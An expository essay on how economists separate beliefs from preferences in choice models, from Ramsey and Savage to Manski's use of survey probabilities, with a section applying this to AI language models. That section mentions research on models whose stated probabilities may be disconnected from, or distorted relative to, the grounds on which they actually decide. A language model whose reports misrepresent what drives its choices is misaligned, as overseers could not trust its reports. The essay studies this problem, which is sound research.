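# Using stated beliefs in models of choice, for people and for AI systems

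## Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

A stated belief is the probability someone gives when asked how likely an event is, such as a 10 percent chance of losing their job this year or a 60 percent chance that a stranger will accept an offer. Economists collect stated beliefs in surveys and laboratory experiments, sometimes paying people for accurate answers, and use them in mathematical models of how people decide. Computer scientists have recently begun to do much the same with AI systems, asking a program for a probability and comparing it with the program's decisions.

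Nobody can observe a belief directly, so researchers can use the report of an agent, meaning any person or system that chooses among actions, as a substitute. The older practice in economics is to work backwards from behaviour without asking the agent. A probability that a researcher works out from an agent's choices or from past events is an inferred belief. But an agent's choices depend on what it wants as well as what it expects, and very different combinations of the two can lead to the same action.

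### Beliefs, preferences and choice models

A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident an agent is that something will happen. A utility is a number that expresses how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

EU(A) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o given A) × U(o)

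The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A walker who maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella.

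Real people are less regular than that. The same person in what looks like the same situation will sometimes do one thing and sometimes the other, so economists use a choice model, a formula that gives the probability of each action from the agent's beliefs and preferences. The most common one is the logit model. For two actions, A and B, it reads:

Pr(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × (V(A) − V(B))))

- Pr(A) is the probability that the agent picks A rather than B.
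- V(A) and V(B) are the expected utilities of the two actions.
- μ is the scale parameter, which governs how closely choices follow the difference in expected utility.
- exp is the exponential function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

*Binary choice*, a set of teaching slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, derives the formula by adding to each action's value a random term the researcher cannot see. When μ is 0, the agent chooses each action half the time. The walker above takes the umbrella about 73 percent of the time when μ is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when μ is 5.

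### One set of choices, many explanations

Suppose a researcher watches the walker on many mornings with the same forecast, sees the walker take the umbrella on 73 percent of them, and wants to infer what the walker thinks the chance of rain is. If the utilities are 5, 0 and 10 as before and μ is 1, the walker believes the chance of rain is 0.6. But suppose the walker minds getting wet less, so that the utilities are 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it. The order of preference is the same, but the walker must now believe the chance of rain is about 0.83 to produce the same 73 percent. Watching for another thousand mornings would measure the 73 percent more precisely, but it would not show which of these two combinations of utilities and belief the walker has.

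Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that no amount of choice data would be enough to answer the question. The scale parameter μ adds another ambiguity, because doubling every utility and halving μ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore commonly set μ to 1 and interpret only the ratios between utilities.

In principle, someone who could observe one person's choices among all conceivable bets might recover both that person's probabilities and their utilities, if the person's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems to this effect. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, regards this as a thought experiment. Economists usually have only one decision from each of many people, who differ from one another.

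Manski's best-known illustration is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half. Manski showed that this is not necessarily evidence that people care about fairness, although experimental economists had taken it as such.

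Take a sum of 10 dollars and two kinds of proposer. A selfish one cares only about the money she ends up with. A fair-minded one cares equally about both players' money; formally, her utility is her own payoff multiplied by the responder's. Each may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer:

- Under the lenient belief, the chance is already one half for an offer of nothing and climbs steadily to certainty at 5 dollars.
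- Under the intermediate belief, it starts at zero and reaches certainty at 5 dollars, and at any point in between it equals the offer divided by what the proposer would keep.
- Under the strict belief, it starts at zero and climbs steadily to certainty only at 10 dollars.

Consider the selfish proposer with the lenient belief. If she offers nothing, she expects to keep 10 dollars half the time, which is worth 5 on average. If she offers 5, she keeps 5 for certain. If she offers 2.50, she keeps 7.50 with probability 0.75, an average of about 5.63, and no other offer does better. Give her the strict belief instead and the offer of 2.50 is worth less than 2 dollars on average, because three responders in four would turn it down. Her best offer is then 5 dollars, though she is exactly as selfish as before. The same calculation for all six types gives these offers:

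| Belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Intermediate | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Strict | 5.00 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types in the table offer half, so an even offer does not show that the proposer is fair-minded. If researchers guess what the proposer believes, their conclusion about her preferences depends on that guess. Those who assume the lenient belief will conclude from an offer of 5 dollars that she is fair-minded, while those who assume the strict belief will conclude from the same offer that she is selfish. Those who assume the intermediate belief cannot infer either from the offer.

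### The assumption that people know the odds

Economists have mostly dealt with the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities given the information they have. In the ultimatum game, the researcher would assume that every proposer knows how often responders actually accept each offer. Once the beliefs are fixed, the researcher only has to find the preferences that fit the choices.

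Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended this assumption in 1948 by comparing economic agents to an expert pool player, who predicts where the ball will go without knowing any physics. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, answers that a pool player works in a stable environment with endless opportunity to practise, and that hardly any important economic decision is like this. For example, a teenager wondering whether a degree would raise her earnings can see what her cousins earn with degrees, but not what they would have earned without them. Labour economists lack the same information and still disagree about the returns to schooling, despite having larger samples and better statistics, so there is little reason to assume that the teenager's beliefs are correct.

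Assuming that people have correct beliefs given their information also creates a practical difficulty, because the researcher has to specify what that information is. This difficulty seems to me to come from modelling habits as much as from principle.

*(Correction to the paragraph above, whose wording I garbled. It should read: "There is also a practical difficulty. To say that people have correct beliefs given their information, a researcher has to say what that information is.")*

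Studies of schooling have made different assumptions about what students expect to earn. One assumed that a student expects the average income of an earlier cohort who chose the same subject. Another assumed that students know how income depends on sex, military service and ability. A third, co-authored by Manski, assumed that they judge by their own test scores and the average score at the college. The choice of assumption matters a good deal. Manski found that if young people ignore their ability when they think about future earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they do not care about the returns to schooling at all.

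The ultimatum game allows a direct check of beliefs against behaviour. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, ran it with a representative sample of the Dutch population and asked proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The 377 proposers' average answers differed substantially from the actual acceptance rates. Nobody paid the proposers for accuracy, so some of the gap may reflect careless answers rather than mistaken beliefs. But carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a model that used the answers predicted behaviour better than one that assumed rational expectations.

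### Asking instead

If choices do not reveal beliefs and assumptions about them are hard to defend, the obvious alternative is to ask people what they believe. For decades economists would not do this, because they had been taught to believe what people do and not what they say. Manski looked for the scientific basis of this rule and found little beyond a 1946 critique of interviews with businessmen and some disappointing results from the 1950s and early 1960s with survey questions about household finances. Those questions used verbal categories, such as whether a family expected to be better or worse off, and two people who both answer "better" may mean quite different things.

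The economist Thomas Juster, who had reported some of the disappointing results himself, drew a different lesson from them. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster (1966) argued that a statement such as "I intend to buy a car" reflects a judgment of probability, because people say yes when the chance seems high enough. A yes-or-no question misses the differences among those who say no, and they account for most purchases. In experiments at the US Census Bureau in 1963 and 1964, the same households answered both kinds of question, and interviewers later found out what they had bought. The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the intentions did, and once Juster had taken the probabilities into account, the intentions added nothing. A tenth of the sample had answered "don't know" about their intentions, but all of them were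 able to give a probability. On average, the stated probabilities were lower than the actual rate of purchase.

Market researchers took up the idea, but economists did not for another 25 years. Large surveys began to include probability questions around 1990. The Bank of Italy's household survey has included them since 1989 and the American Health and Retirement Study since 1992, typically with the wording "What do you think is the percent chance that...?" People answer such questions at least as readily as verbal ones and use the whole scale, though they round to multiples of 5 or 10. Sceptics had told Manski that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. People's answers are mostly sensible when the event matters in their own lives, but teenagers' estimates of their chance of dying within the next few years were highly inaccurate and sometimes inconsistent.

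Laboratory experimenters have a separate tradition of measuring beliefs. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace it to a 1926 proposal by the philosopher Frank Ramsey to measure a person's confidence by the bets she would take. Experimenters now commonly pay people according to a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment by comparing a person's stated belief with what then happens. Surveys rarely do this, because somebody would have to verify whether each event occurred.

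### The same problem in AI systems

Most of these AI systems are large language models. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and writes by picking one small piece of text after another. Developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on a large body of writing. The prompt is the text a user or developer supplies, and the context window is all the text the model can take into account at one time, including what it has already written. An instance is a language model together with the text it is working from. Two instances with the same weights can give different answers because their texts differ or because the picking involves chance.

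One reason to separate an AI system's beliefs from its goals is that different combinations of the two can produce the same choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient any follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the user, and an observer who sees only its behavior cannot tell which.

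Two agents can skip the same follow-up question for different reasons, and each needs a different fix. Suppose that both agents' diagnoses are right 90 percent of the time, that a wrong diagnosis does 100 units of harm, and that a follow-up question would always catch the mistake. The first agent is overconfident: it is 99 percent sure of its diagnosis, so it expects a question to prevent only 1 unit of harm, and it doesn't ask because it counts the burden on the patient as 2. The second agent is 90 percent sure, so it expects a question to prevent 10 units, but it doesn't ask because it counts the burden as 12. If a developer corrects the first agent's confidence to 90 percent, it will start asking, because the expected benefit of 10 now exceeds the burden of 2. Better information about its accuracy won't change what the second agent does, because its confidence is already correct. The developer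 would have to lower the weight it gives to the burden on the patient.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a companion paper by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes the identification problem for language models in economists' terms. A diagnosis of illness may come from a high probability of disease or from a strong aversion to missing a case. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the diagnosis makes sense only when the probability of disease is above 50 percent, but if a missed case is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. Assuming rational expectations, meaning that the model's probabilities are correct, would rule out the overconfidence the researchers are looking for, so they ask the model for its probability. They can assume less than economists studying people, who can at least suppose that people prefer more money to less.

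### Three views of what a report is

How useful such an answer is depends on what we mean by a belief. Many decision theorists treat beliefs as constructs that a researcher infers from choices. On this view, saying that the walker believes rain has a probability of 0.6 means only that her choices fit a model containing that number. This is an as-if belief, and it need not correspond to anything in her head. Economists who use expected utility only to predict behaviour can accept this view. For them, the walker's stated belief is at most a convenient hint about which number to try in the model.

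Manski's programme assumes instead that reports measure something that helps to drive choice. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued for this view in 1974, saying that a person bets on a team because she thinks it will win and does not learn what she thinks by looking at her bets. The strongest form of this view, the causal reading of belief, holds that a belief is a real state of the agent and that changing it would change the choice. This reading is more open to refutation than the as-if view, because an experiment that changed the belief but not the choice would count against it.

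A more sceptical view holds that reports of belief are produced separately from choices. A person asked for a percentage may come up with one on the spot, in a way that has little to do with how she decides. The worry is stronger for language models. Yamin and colleagues point out that a probability produced on request might be just more text, unconnected with any decision the model makes, and that training could teach a model to state distorted probabilities. Accuracy alone would not remove the doubt, because a model could assign 70 percent to events that happen 70 percent of the time and still decide on other grounds.

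## The view that beliefs are constructs read from choices

The as-if view grew out of attempts to measure belief by betting, such as Ramsey's in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Ramsey argued that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, for example by betting. He rejected measuring a belief by the strength of the feeling that accompanies it, because people often feel nothing about the things they are most certain of.

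Money makes a poor yardstick for the purpose, because a second hundred pounds may matter less to someone than the first. Ramsey therefore began by constructing a scale of value. He looked for a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake and on which she would as soon bet one way as the other, and he took her degree of belief in it to be one half. If she is indifferent between some outcome for certain and an even-chance bet between a better and a worse one, the first outcome lies halfway between the other two in value. Repeating the exercise fills in the scale, and any other belief then follows from a single bet:

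degree of belief = (value of the sure outcome − value if the bet loses) / (value if the bet wins − value if the bet loses)

For example, suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10 on her scale. If she is indifferent between the outcome worth 4 and a bet that gives her the outcome worth 10 if it rains and the outcome worth 0 otherwise, her degree of belief in rain is 4/10.

At this stage, Ramsey treated the degree of a belief as a causal property of the belief, not as a construct. Patrick Suppes, in *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief*, emphasises Ramsey's demand for a psychological method of measurement. Ramsey later replaced this psychological reading in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, with one in which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

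The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a simpler method. If someone regards 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.4. If she would also pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't rain, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for $1.10 and pay back exactly one dollar, whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that a person who avoids sure losses of this kind must set prices that obey the laws of probability.

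Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that philosophers often misread de Finetti as having defined probability as betting behaviour. De Finetti worried that people might hide their real opinions from a bookmaker, and that the value of money does not rise in proportion to the amount. These worries make sense only if people have opinions that their bets can mismeasure. He later preferred a scoring rule because it involves no bookmaker, and in *On the Probability Concept* he called probability a psychological concept. On Berkovitz's account, de Finetti does share instrumentalism with the as-if view, in that he thought of probabilities as tools for managing uncertainty and did not think that using them required any position on what the world is ultimately like.

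Berkovitz also notes that people may never have thought about an event until somebody offers them a bet on it, and that the offer may prompt them to work out a probability. If so, anyone who suspects that people make up their survey answers should have some of the same suspicion about bets.

### What Savage proved

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the result that most later economists rely on. Savage described a decision as a choice among acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. For example, leaving the umbrella at home is an act whose consequence is getting wet if it rains and walking unencumbered if it doesn't. Savage assumed that a person can rank all such acts and that her ranking satisfies certain axioms. He proved that there are then probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences such that she prefers one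 act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

Most of the axioms require consistency. Her ranking of acts must be complete and free of cycles. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states must not affect which act she prefers, a condition Savage called the sure-thing principle. Her ranking of consequences must be the same in every state, and the size of the prize must not affect which of two events she would rather bet on.

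Comparing bets on rain with bets on coin tosses turns such a ranking into a number. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times, which can produce 1,024 sequences of heads and tails, and the walker is indifferent about which sequence wins her a prize. Each sequence then has a probability of 1/1,024. If she prefers a bet on rain to a bet on 307 of the sequences, but prefers a bet on 308 of them to a bet on rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses would narrow the range.

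The theorem shows that a calculation with these numbers would reproduce the walker's ranking, even if she followed a habit or asked her sister. It does not show that she computes anything or that her beliefs are sensible. As Manski stresses, the axioms do not restrict what a person expects, so someone who is sure of rain every day in the Sahara can satisfy them.

Savage's theorem also requires the walker to rank acts that nobody could perform. It assumes that every consequence has a constant act that produces it in all states, including one that lets her walk through a downpour and stay dry while carrying nothing. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) gives a version of the theorem without this assumption, though it covers fewer acts.

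Real people also violate the axioms, sometimes in ways that leave no probability to infer. *On rereading Savage* (2021) discusses a case devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite. Economists have responded with models in which a person has a set of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favourable one. On the as-if view, this only changes the formula, but anyone who thinks beliefs are real has to ask which formula describes the person.

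### The case for being content with constructs

Friedman defended this indifference to psychology in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), where he gave another example besides the pool player. The leaves on a tree are arranged as if each had tried to get as much sunlight as possible, given the position of its neighbours. Leaves have no such aim, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will be denser on the sunny side. Friedman thought economists should judge a theory of choice the same way, by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions describe what goes on in people's heads.

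Friedman's argument is stronger where something other than calculation would make people behave as predicted. Nau and McCardle (1991) describe one such mechanism. A trader whose prices allow others a sure profit will lose money to them until he changes his prices or leaves the market. According to Nau and McCardle, the survivors look as though they are optimising because they have adapted to the market, and the individuals may be following quite crude rules. An economist who predicts their prices by assuming they give an event a probability of 0.4 would gain little by finding out whether any of them actually holds that belief. The economist can apply the same method to a firm or a committee, where it is unclear whose beliefs would count, and some philosophers take a similar view of language models.

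### How researchers recover beliefs without asking

Inferring a probability from betting odds, as de Finetti did, works only if the bettor values each extra dollar equally. Experimenters can avoid this assumption by matching a bet on an event to a lottery with known odds. They offer a person a choice between 100 dollars if it rains and a lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability p, and vary p until she is indifferent. Since the prizes are identical, the result does not depend on how much she values 100 dollars or whether she dislikes risk. If she is indifferent at p = 0.4, her inferred probability of rain is 0.4.

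Most important decisions have no matching lottery. For these, economists use a structural model, a set of equations for how people with given beliefs and preferences would choose over time, and look for the beliefs that best fit the recorded choices. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) showed how to do this without assuming rational expectations. The method does assume that the researcher knows the discount factor, which expresses how much less people value the future than the present, and the distribution of the preference shocks, which are unrecorded influences on each choice.

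Their method for decisions with a final date relies on there being fewer years left as the date approaches. The value of taking a job has an immediate part, which is the same every year, and a future part, which depends on what the person expects the job to lead to and on how many years remain. Subtracting one year's value from the next cancels the immediate part and leaves a difference that depends on expectations, so changes in people's choices over the years reveal what they expect. The method requires those expectations to stay the same throughout, which rules out learning.

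An and colleagues applied their approach to an American household survey to study how women decide whether to work. Compared with what actually happened to household income, the women's inferred beliefs were too optimistic about it rising when it was low and too pessimistic about it falling when it was high. According to the model, women on low and medium incomes would work more if they had correct expectations, and women on high incomes would work less.

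These results are striking given that no one was asked a question, but they depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. Suppose a woman believes a job offers a 60 percent chance of a gain next year, and she values next year's gains at 75 percent of this year's. The prospect is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 of the same gain today. A researcher who sets the discount factor at 0.9 will infer from the same choice that she believes the chance is 50 percent, because 0.5 × 0.9 is also 0.45, and will conclude that she is more pessimistic than she is.

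### When money is worth more in the rain

Matching and Savage's theorem share a further assumption, that a prize is worth the same to a person whichever event occurs. Economists call utility state-dependent when this is false. Suppose the walker thinks the probability of rain is 1/3, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her in rain because she will need a taxi. Her friend thinks the probability is 1/2 and values a dollar equally in both kinds of weather. Here is how they would evaluate three bets:

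| Payment in rain | Payment in dry weather | Expected utility, walker | Expected utility, friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 9 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 4.00 |

Both women rank these bets, and any others, in the same order. For a bet that pays a in rain and b in dry weather, the walker's expected utility is 1/3 × 2a + 2/3 × b, or 2/3 × (a + b), which is always four thirds of her friend's, 1/2 × (a + b). Even the noise in their choices would not tell them apart, because the scale parameter of the logit model can absorb the difference.

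Matching gives the wrong answer for the walker as well. A one-dollar bet on rain is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 to her. She could win a lottery in either kind of weather, so a dollar won that way is worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 on average. She is therefore indifferent between the bet and a one-dollar lottery when the lottery's chance of winning is 1/2, and the experimenter will record 1/2 as her probability of rain.

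Robert Aumann described the difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation may prefer betting on her survival to betting on a coin toss, even if he thinks her chances are even, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage replied that the problem was serious but he was prepared to live with it until something better came along.

Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that one can replace a person's probabilities p with almost any others, q, and leave all her choices unchanged by multiplying her utility in each state s by p(s)/q(s). The friend's bets would equally suit someone who is 99 percent sure of rain and values a dollar 99 times as much in dry weather. Baccelli points out that one could attribute the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently they behave. The axioms allow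 this because they require only that a person rank consequences in the same order in every state, and all these people prefer more money to less in any weather.

Bets cannot even establish what a person considers impossible. Someone who will not pay a cent for a ticket that pays out on her own death may be certain that she will live, or she may have no use for money when she is dead. Savage's theorem is still correct, but the probability it identifies is unique only among representations in which utility does not depend on the state, and bets cannot test that restriction.

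Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the uniqueness of Savage's probability to the implicit assumption that a constant act, which gives the same outcome in every state, also has the same utility in every state. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler dropped this assumption, accepted that many probabilities would then fit the same choices, and looked for an economic reason to select one. Karni and Jacques Drèze also studied cases in which people can influence events. If a shopkeeper would receive the same money whether or not her shop burns down, but still makes an effort to prevent a fire, she evidently prefers that the shop survive. Her bets alone would not have shown this preference.

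Baccelli replies that influence is not enough in general, because effort lowers utility and this may hide the influence. For example, an investment might pay 49, 25 or 1. One person has no influence over it, gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and values money dollar for dollar, so this person values the investment at 25. Another person expects to improve her chances to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 by working at it, and her utility, which takes account of the effort, is the square root of the payment. Her expected utility is (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, which is the utility of 25 for certain. She therefore also values the investment at 25, and an observer cannot tell the two people apart.

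Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed another remedy in 1983: asking people how they would choose if the probabilities were different. For example, a researcher could ask whether they would rather have an extra dollar in rain or in dry weather if the chance of rain were exactly one half. The walker would say in rain, and her friend would have no preference. Once the researcher has established how much more the walker values a dollar in rain, her bets reveal her probability of 1/3. But nobody can observe a choice made under probabilities that the chooser does not hold, so the researcher has to rely on what she says. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution has to draw on preferences that go beyond choices in this way. If that is right, an economist who ignores what people say cannot separate beliefs from values even in principle.

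An as-if theorist can reject the remedy and keep the betting rates. Nau and McCardle regard personal probabilities and utilities as inseparable and partly indeterminate. The theorist can predict every bet the walker will make on rain from the number 1/2, without knowing that it combines a belief of 1/3 with a need for taxis. This position is consistent, but a theorist who takes it can no longer claim that bets reveal beliefs.

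### Objections from philosophers

Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) raises a problem that would remain even if money were worth the same in every state. Multiplying each probability from Savage's theorem by 9 and adding 1 gives numbers from 1 to 10, which do not obey the laws of probability. But a rule other than expected utility can combine these numbers with utilities and yield exactly the same choices. The theorem therefore gives no reason to say that the agent's real degrees of belief are the probabilities rather than the new numbers, unless one already has grounds for thinking that she maximises expected utility.

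In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has rid himself of all desires. He has no preferences, so he has no betting behaviour to interpret, but he can still look at a darkening sky and think that rain is likely. If beliefs were only constructs from preferences, he would have no beliefs. The claim is about what belief is, so the example only has to be possible, even if a monk with no preferences would be unlikely to survive for long.

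Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), object that the theorems do not apply to the people whose beliefs we want to understand. Psychologists have found that people systematically violate the theorems' axioms, so on a strict reading most of us would have no degrees of belief. We could instead define a person's beliefs by the model that best fits their choices, but the resulting numbers would only summarise those choices, so we would have little reason to expect them to explain anything.

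These objections are strong against defining belief as a pattern in choices. They are much weaker against the position economists usually defend, which is the more modest one that a probability is a useful number, with no further claim about what belief is.

### Mentalism and behaviourism in economics

Franz Dietrich and Christian List think that even the modest position is bad science. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), they contrast behaviourism, on which beliefs and preferences only redescribe behaviour, with mentalism, on which they are real mental states that explain it. They argue that economists should accept beliefs, as physicists accept electrons, because their best theories need them, even though no one can observe them directly. Dietrich and List also separate what a theory is about from the evidence for it. Even if choices are the main evidence about beliefs,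 beliefs need not consist of choices, and economists need not ignore what people say or what psychologists discover.

Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues that economists who claim to study only choices rely on beliefs without admitting it. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice does not reveal that he prefers death to life with Juliet, although that life was available to him.

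Johanna Thoma (*In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, 2021) accepts part of this. An economist has to describe Romeo's options as he understood them, which requires some claims about his mind. But Thoma holds that this concession is limited, and that the economist can still treat preferences as patterns in choice among the options so described. This seems a reasonable defence of preferences. It gives less support to treating beliefs as constructs too, because the economist needs information about Romeo's beliefs before she can infer anything from his choices.

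### What follows for stated beliefs

On the as-if view, a stated probability is one more piece of behaviour. The walker's answer of "60 percent" may or may not help predict whether she takes the umbrella. Such answers did improve the predictions for Juster's car buyers and the Dutch proposers, but an as-if theorist can accept both results without concluding that anyone has measured a belief.

This attitude leaves researchers free to adjust the answers. If people who say 70 percent usually behave as though the probability were 55 percent, researchers can put 55 percent into the model, regardless of whether these people exaggerate, misunderstand percentages or decide on some other basis. The reason for the gap matters a great deal to anyone who accepts the causal reading. Either the 70 percent is a sincere report of the state that produces the choice, and something else must explain the gap,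 or the researcher has failed to measure the belief.

More data of the same kind will rarely show which of the two views is right. Suppose the walker and her friend both hear a forecast that is twice as likely to come before rain as before dry weather. The walker's probability of rain rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and her friend's from 1/2 to 2/3. Both women now give a dollar in rain twice the weight of a dollar in dry weather, so they still make the same bets and would differ only in their answers if asked for the probability of rain.

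Now suppose a source they both trust completely tells them the chance of rain had been exactly 1/3 before the forecast, and that the forecast was worthless. The walker returns to her original belief and will again pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Her friend now also believes 1/3, but she values money equally in all weather, so she will pay only 33 cents. A researcher could have predicted this difference by asking them for their probabilities at the outset and treating the answers as reports of real states, but could not have predicted it from their earlier bets alone.

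This suggests what evidence could separate the views. The causal reading implies that a belief measured in one task should help to predict choices in very different tasks, and that changing only the belief should move all of those choices in a predictable direction. Economists have tested this in experiments, some of which use instrumental variables, a statistical method, to isolate the effect of the changed belief. The as-if view doesn't predict any particular result, since a modeller can always fit new numbers to the new choices. If the original reports kept predicting what people did after each change, it would be hard to explain why without supposing that the reports had measured something real. If researchers instead had to infer a new belief for every task, that would count against the causal reading but not against the as-if view.

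## The view that stated beliefs measure what drives choice

Manski proposes to address the identification problem by adding stated beliefs to the choice model, alongside data on what people chose. The beliefs don't have to be correct, as long as people report them faithfully. The researcher still has to make assumptions about how preferences vary in the population, and Manski accepts that nobody can test these.

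Suppose someone pays 20 to insure against a loss of 100. An analyst who assumes the chance of a loss is 10 percent will conclude that the buyer is averse to risk, because she paid 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. But if the buyer believes the chance is 30 percent, her expected loss is 30, and someone indifferent to risk would have bought the policy too.

We can express this with a single preference weight, w. Suppose paying the premium lowers her utility by 20 units and the loss lowers it by 100 × w. If w is 1, she is neutral towards risk, and if w is above 1, she is averse to it. She gains by buying whenever 100 × w × p is more than 20, where p is her probability of a loss. Her purchase therefore implies that w is above 2 if p is 0.1, but only that w is above two thirds if p is 0.3.

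### From reports to preference weights

One purchase sets only a lower limit on w, so researchers combine the choices and reports of many people. They first ask each person how likely each relevant outcome would be under every available action, including those she didn't take. A student's decision to go to university, for example, depended as much on what she expected from the alternative as on what she expected from university.

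These questions need careful wording. Manski and Jeff Dominitz asked students what they would earn at ages 30 and 40 if they stopped at a high school diploma, and if they had a bachelor's degree. They deliberately gave no reason why either would happen. A student told to imagine choosing to stop after high school might assume she had done so because of a very good job offer, and then give a figure too high for the comparison she actually faces. Manski was not certain that the students had understood the distinction.

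The next step is to compute the expected utility of each action, leaving the weights unknown:

V(a) = w1 × P(outcome 1 given a) + w2 × P(outcome 2 given a) + ...

The logit model then turns these values into a probability for each action. The researcher looks for the weights, and the scale parameter μ, that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice, this means maximising the log-likelihood:

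log L(w, μ) = sum over all people of log Pr(the action that person took)

In a hypothetical example, 200 people can buy the insurance policy. Half of them state a 10 percent chance of loss, and 27 of these buy it. The other half state 30 percent, and 73 of these buy it. In the logit model, the probability of buying depends on μ × (100 × w × p − 20). This value must be about −1 for a purchase rate of 27 percent and about +1 for 73 percent, and it meets both conditions when w is 1 and μ is 0.1. These people are neutral towards risk but disagree about how large the risk is.

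An analyst who ignored the reports and assumed that everyone believed the risk was 10 percent would conclude that w is 2. Since 100 of the 200 people bought, the average person would have to be indifferent, so 100 × w × 0.1 would have to equal 20. But when the model includes the reports, a weight of 2, even with the best choice of μ, makes the observed purchases about 59,000 times less probable than a weight of 1 does.

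A shortcut is to ask people how likely they are to make the choice itself, as Juster did with car buyers. Manski's survey asked Americans aged 50 to 64 for the chance that they would buy the optional part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, at the premium at the time, about $45 a month, and at $90. This requires no theory of how people decide, but they must predict their own behaviour well. Researchers can also treat the answers as choices and estimate preferences from them. Blass, Lach and Manski (2008) did this in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models* to find out how much Israeli households value a reliable electricity supply.

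### Contraception in Chicago and Mozambique

Adeline Delavande was among the first to use the full method in a field study. For *Pill, Patch or Shot?*, she interviewed a small sample of sexually active young women in Chicago about the effectiveness and side effects they expected from different contraceptives. Their answers were close to the population figures on average but varied widely among the women, so the average would have been a poor substitute for individual beliefs. Delavande found that effectiveness, protection against sexually transmitted diseases and the partner's disapproval mattered most to their choices. But 97 of the 100 women in the analysis already used modern contraception, so she could learn little about why a woman might use none.

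Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025), in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, studied that question among 584 women in southern Mozambique. All were married or living with a partner, and none wanted a child within the next two years, yet 30 percent used no contraception. Interviewers gave each woman 20 dried beans and asked how many represented her chance of becoming pregnant within 12 months if she used no method, and then with each method she knew of. They repeated this for side effects, her partner's approval, her chance of hiding the method from him, and several other outcomes.

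On average, the women put the chance of pregnancy without contraception at 78 percent, compared with the World Health Organization's figure of 85 percent, and 40 percent of them underestimated it. Their estimates for hormonal methods were much less accurate. They put the chance of an implant failing within a year at 25 percent, when the true figure is below 1 percent.

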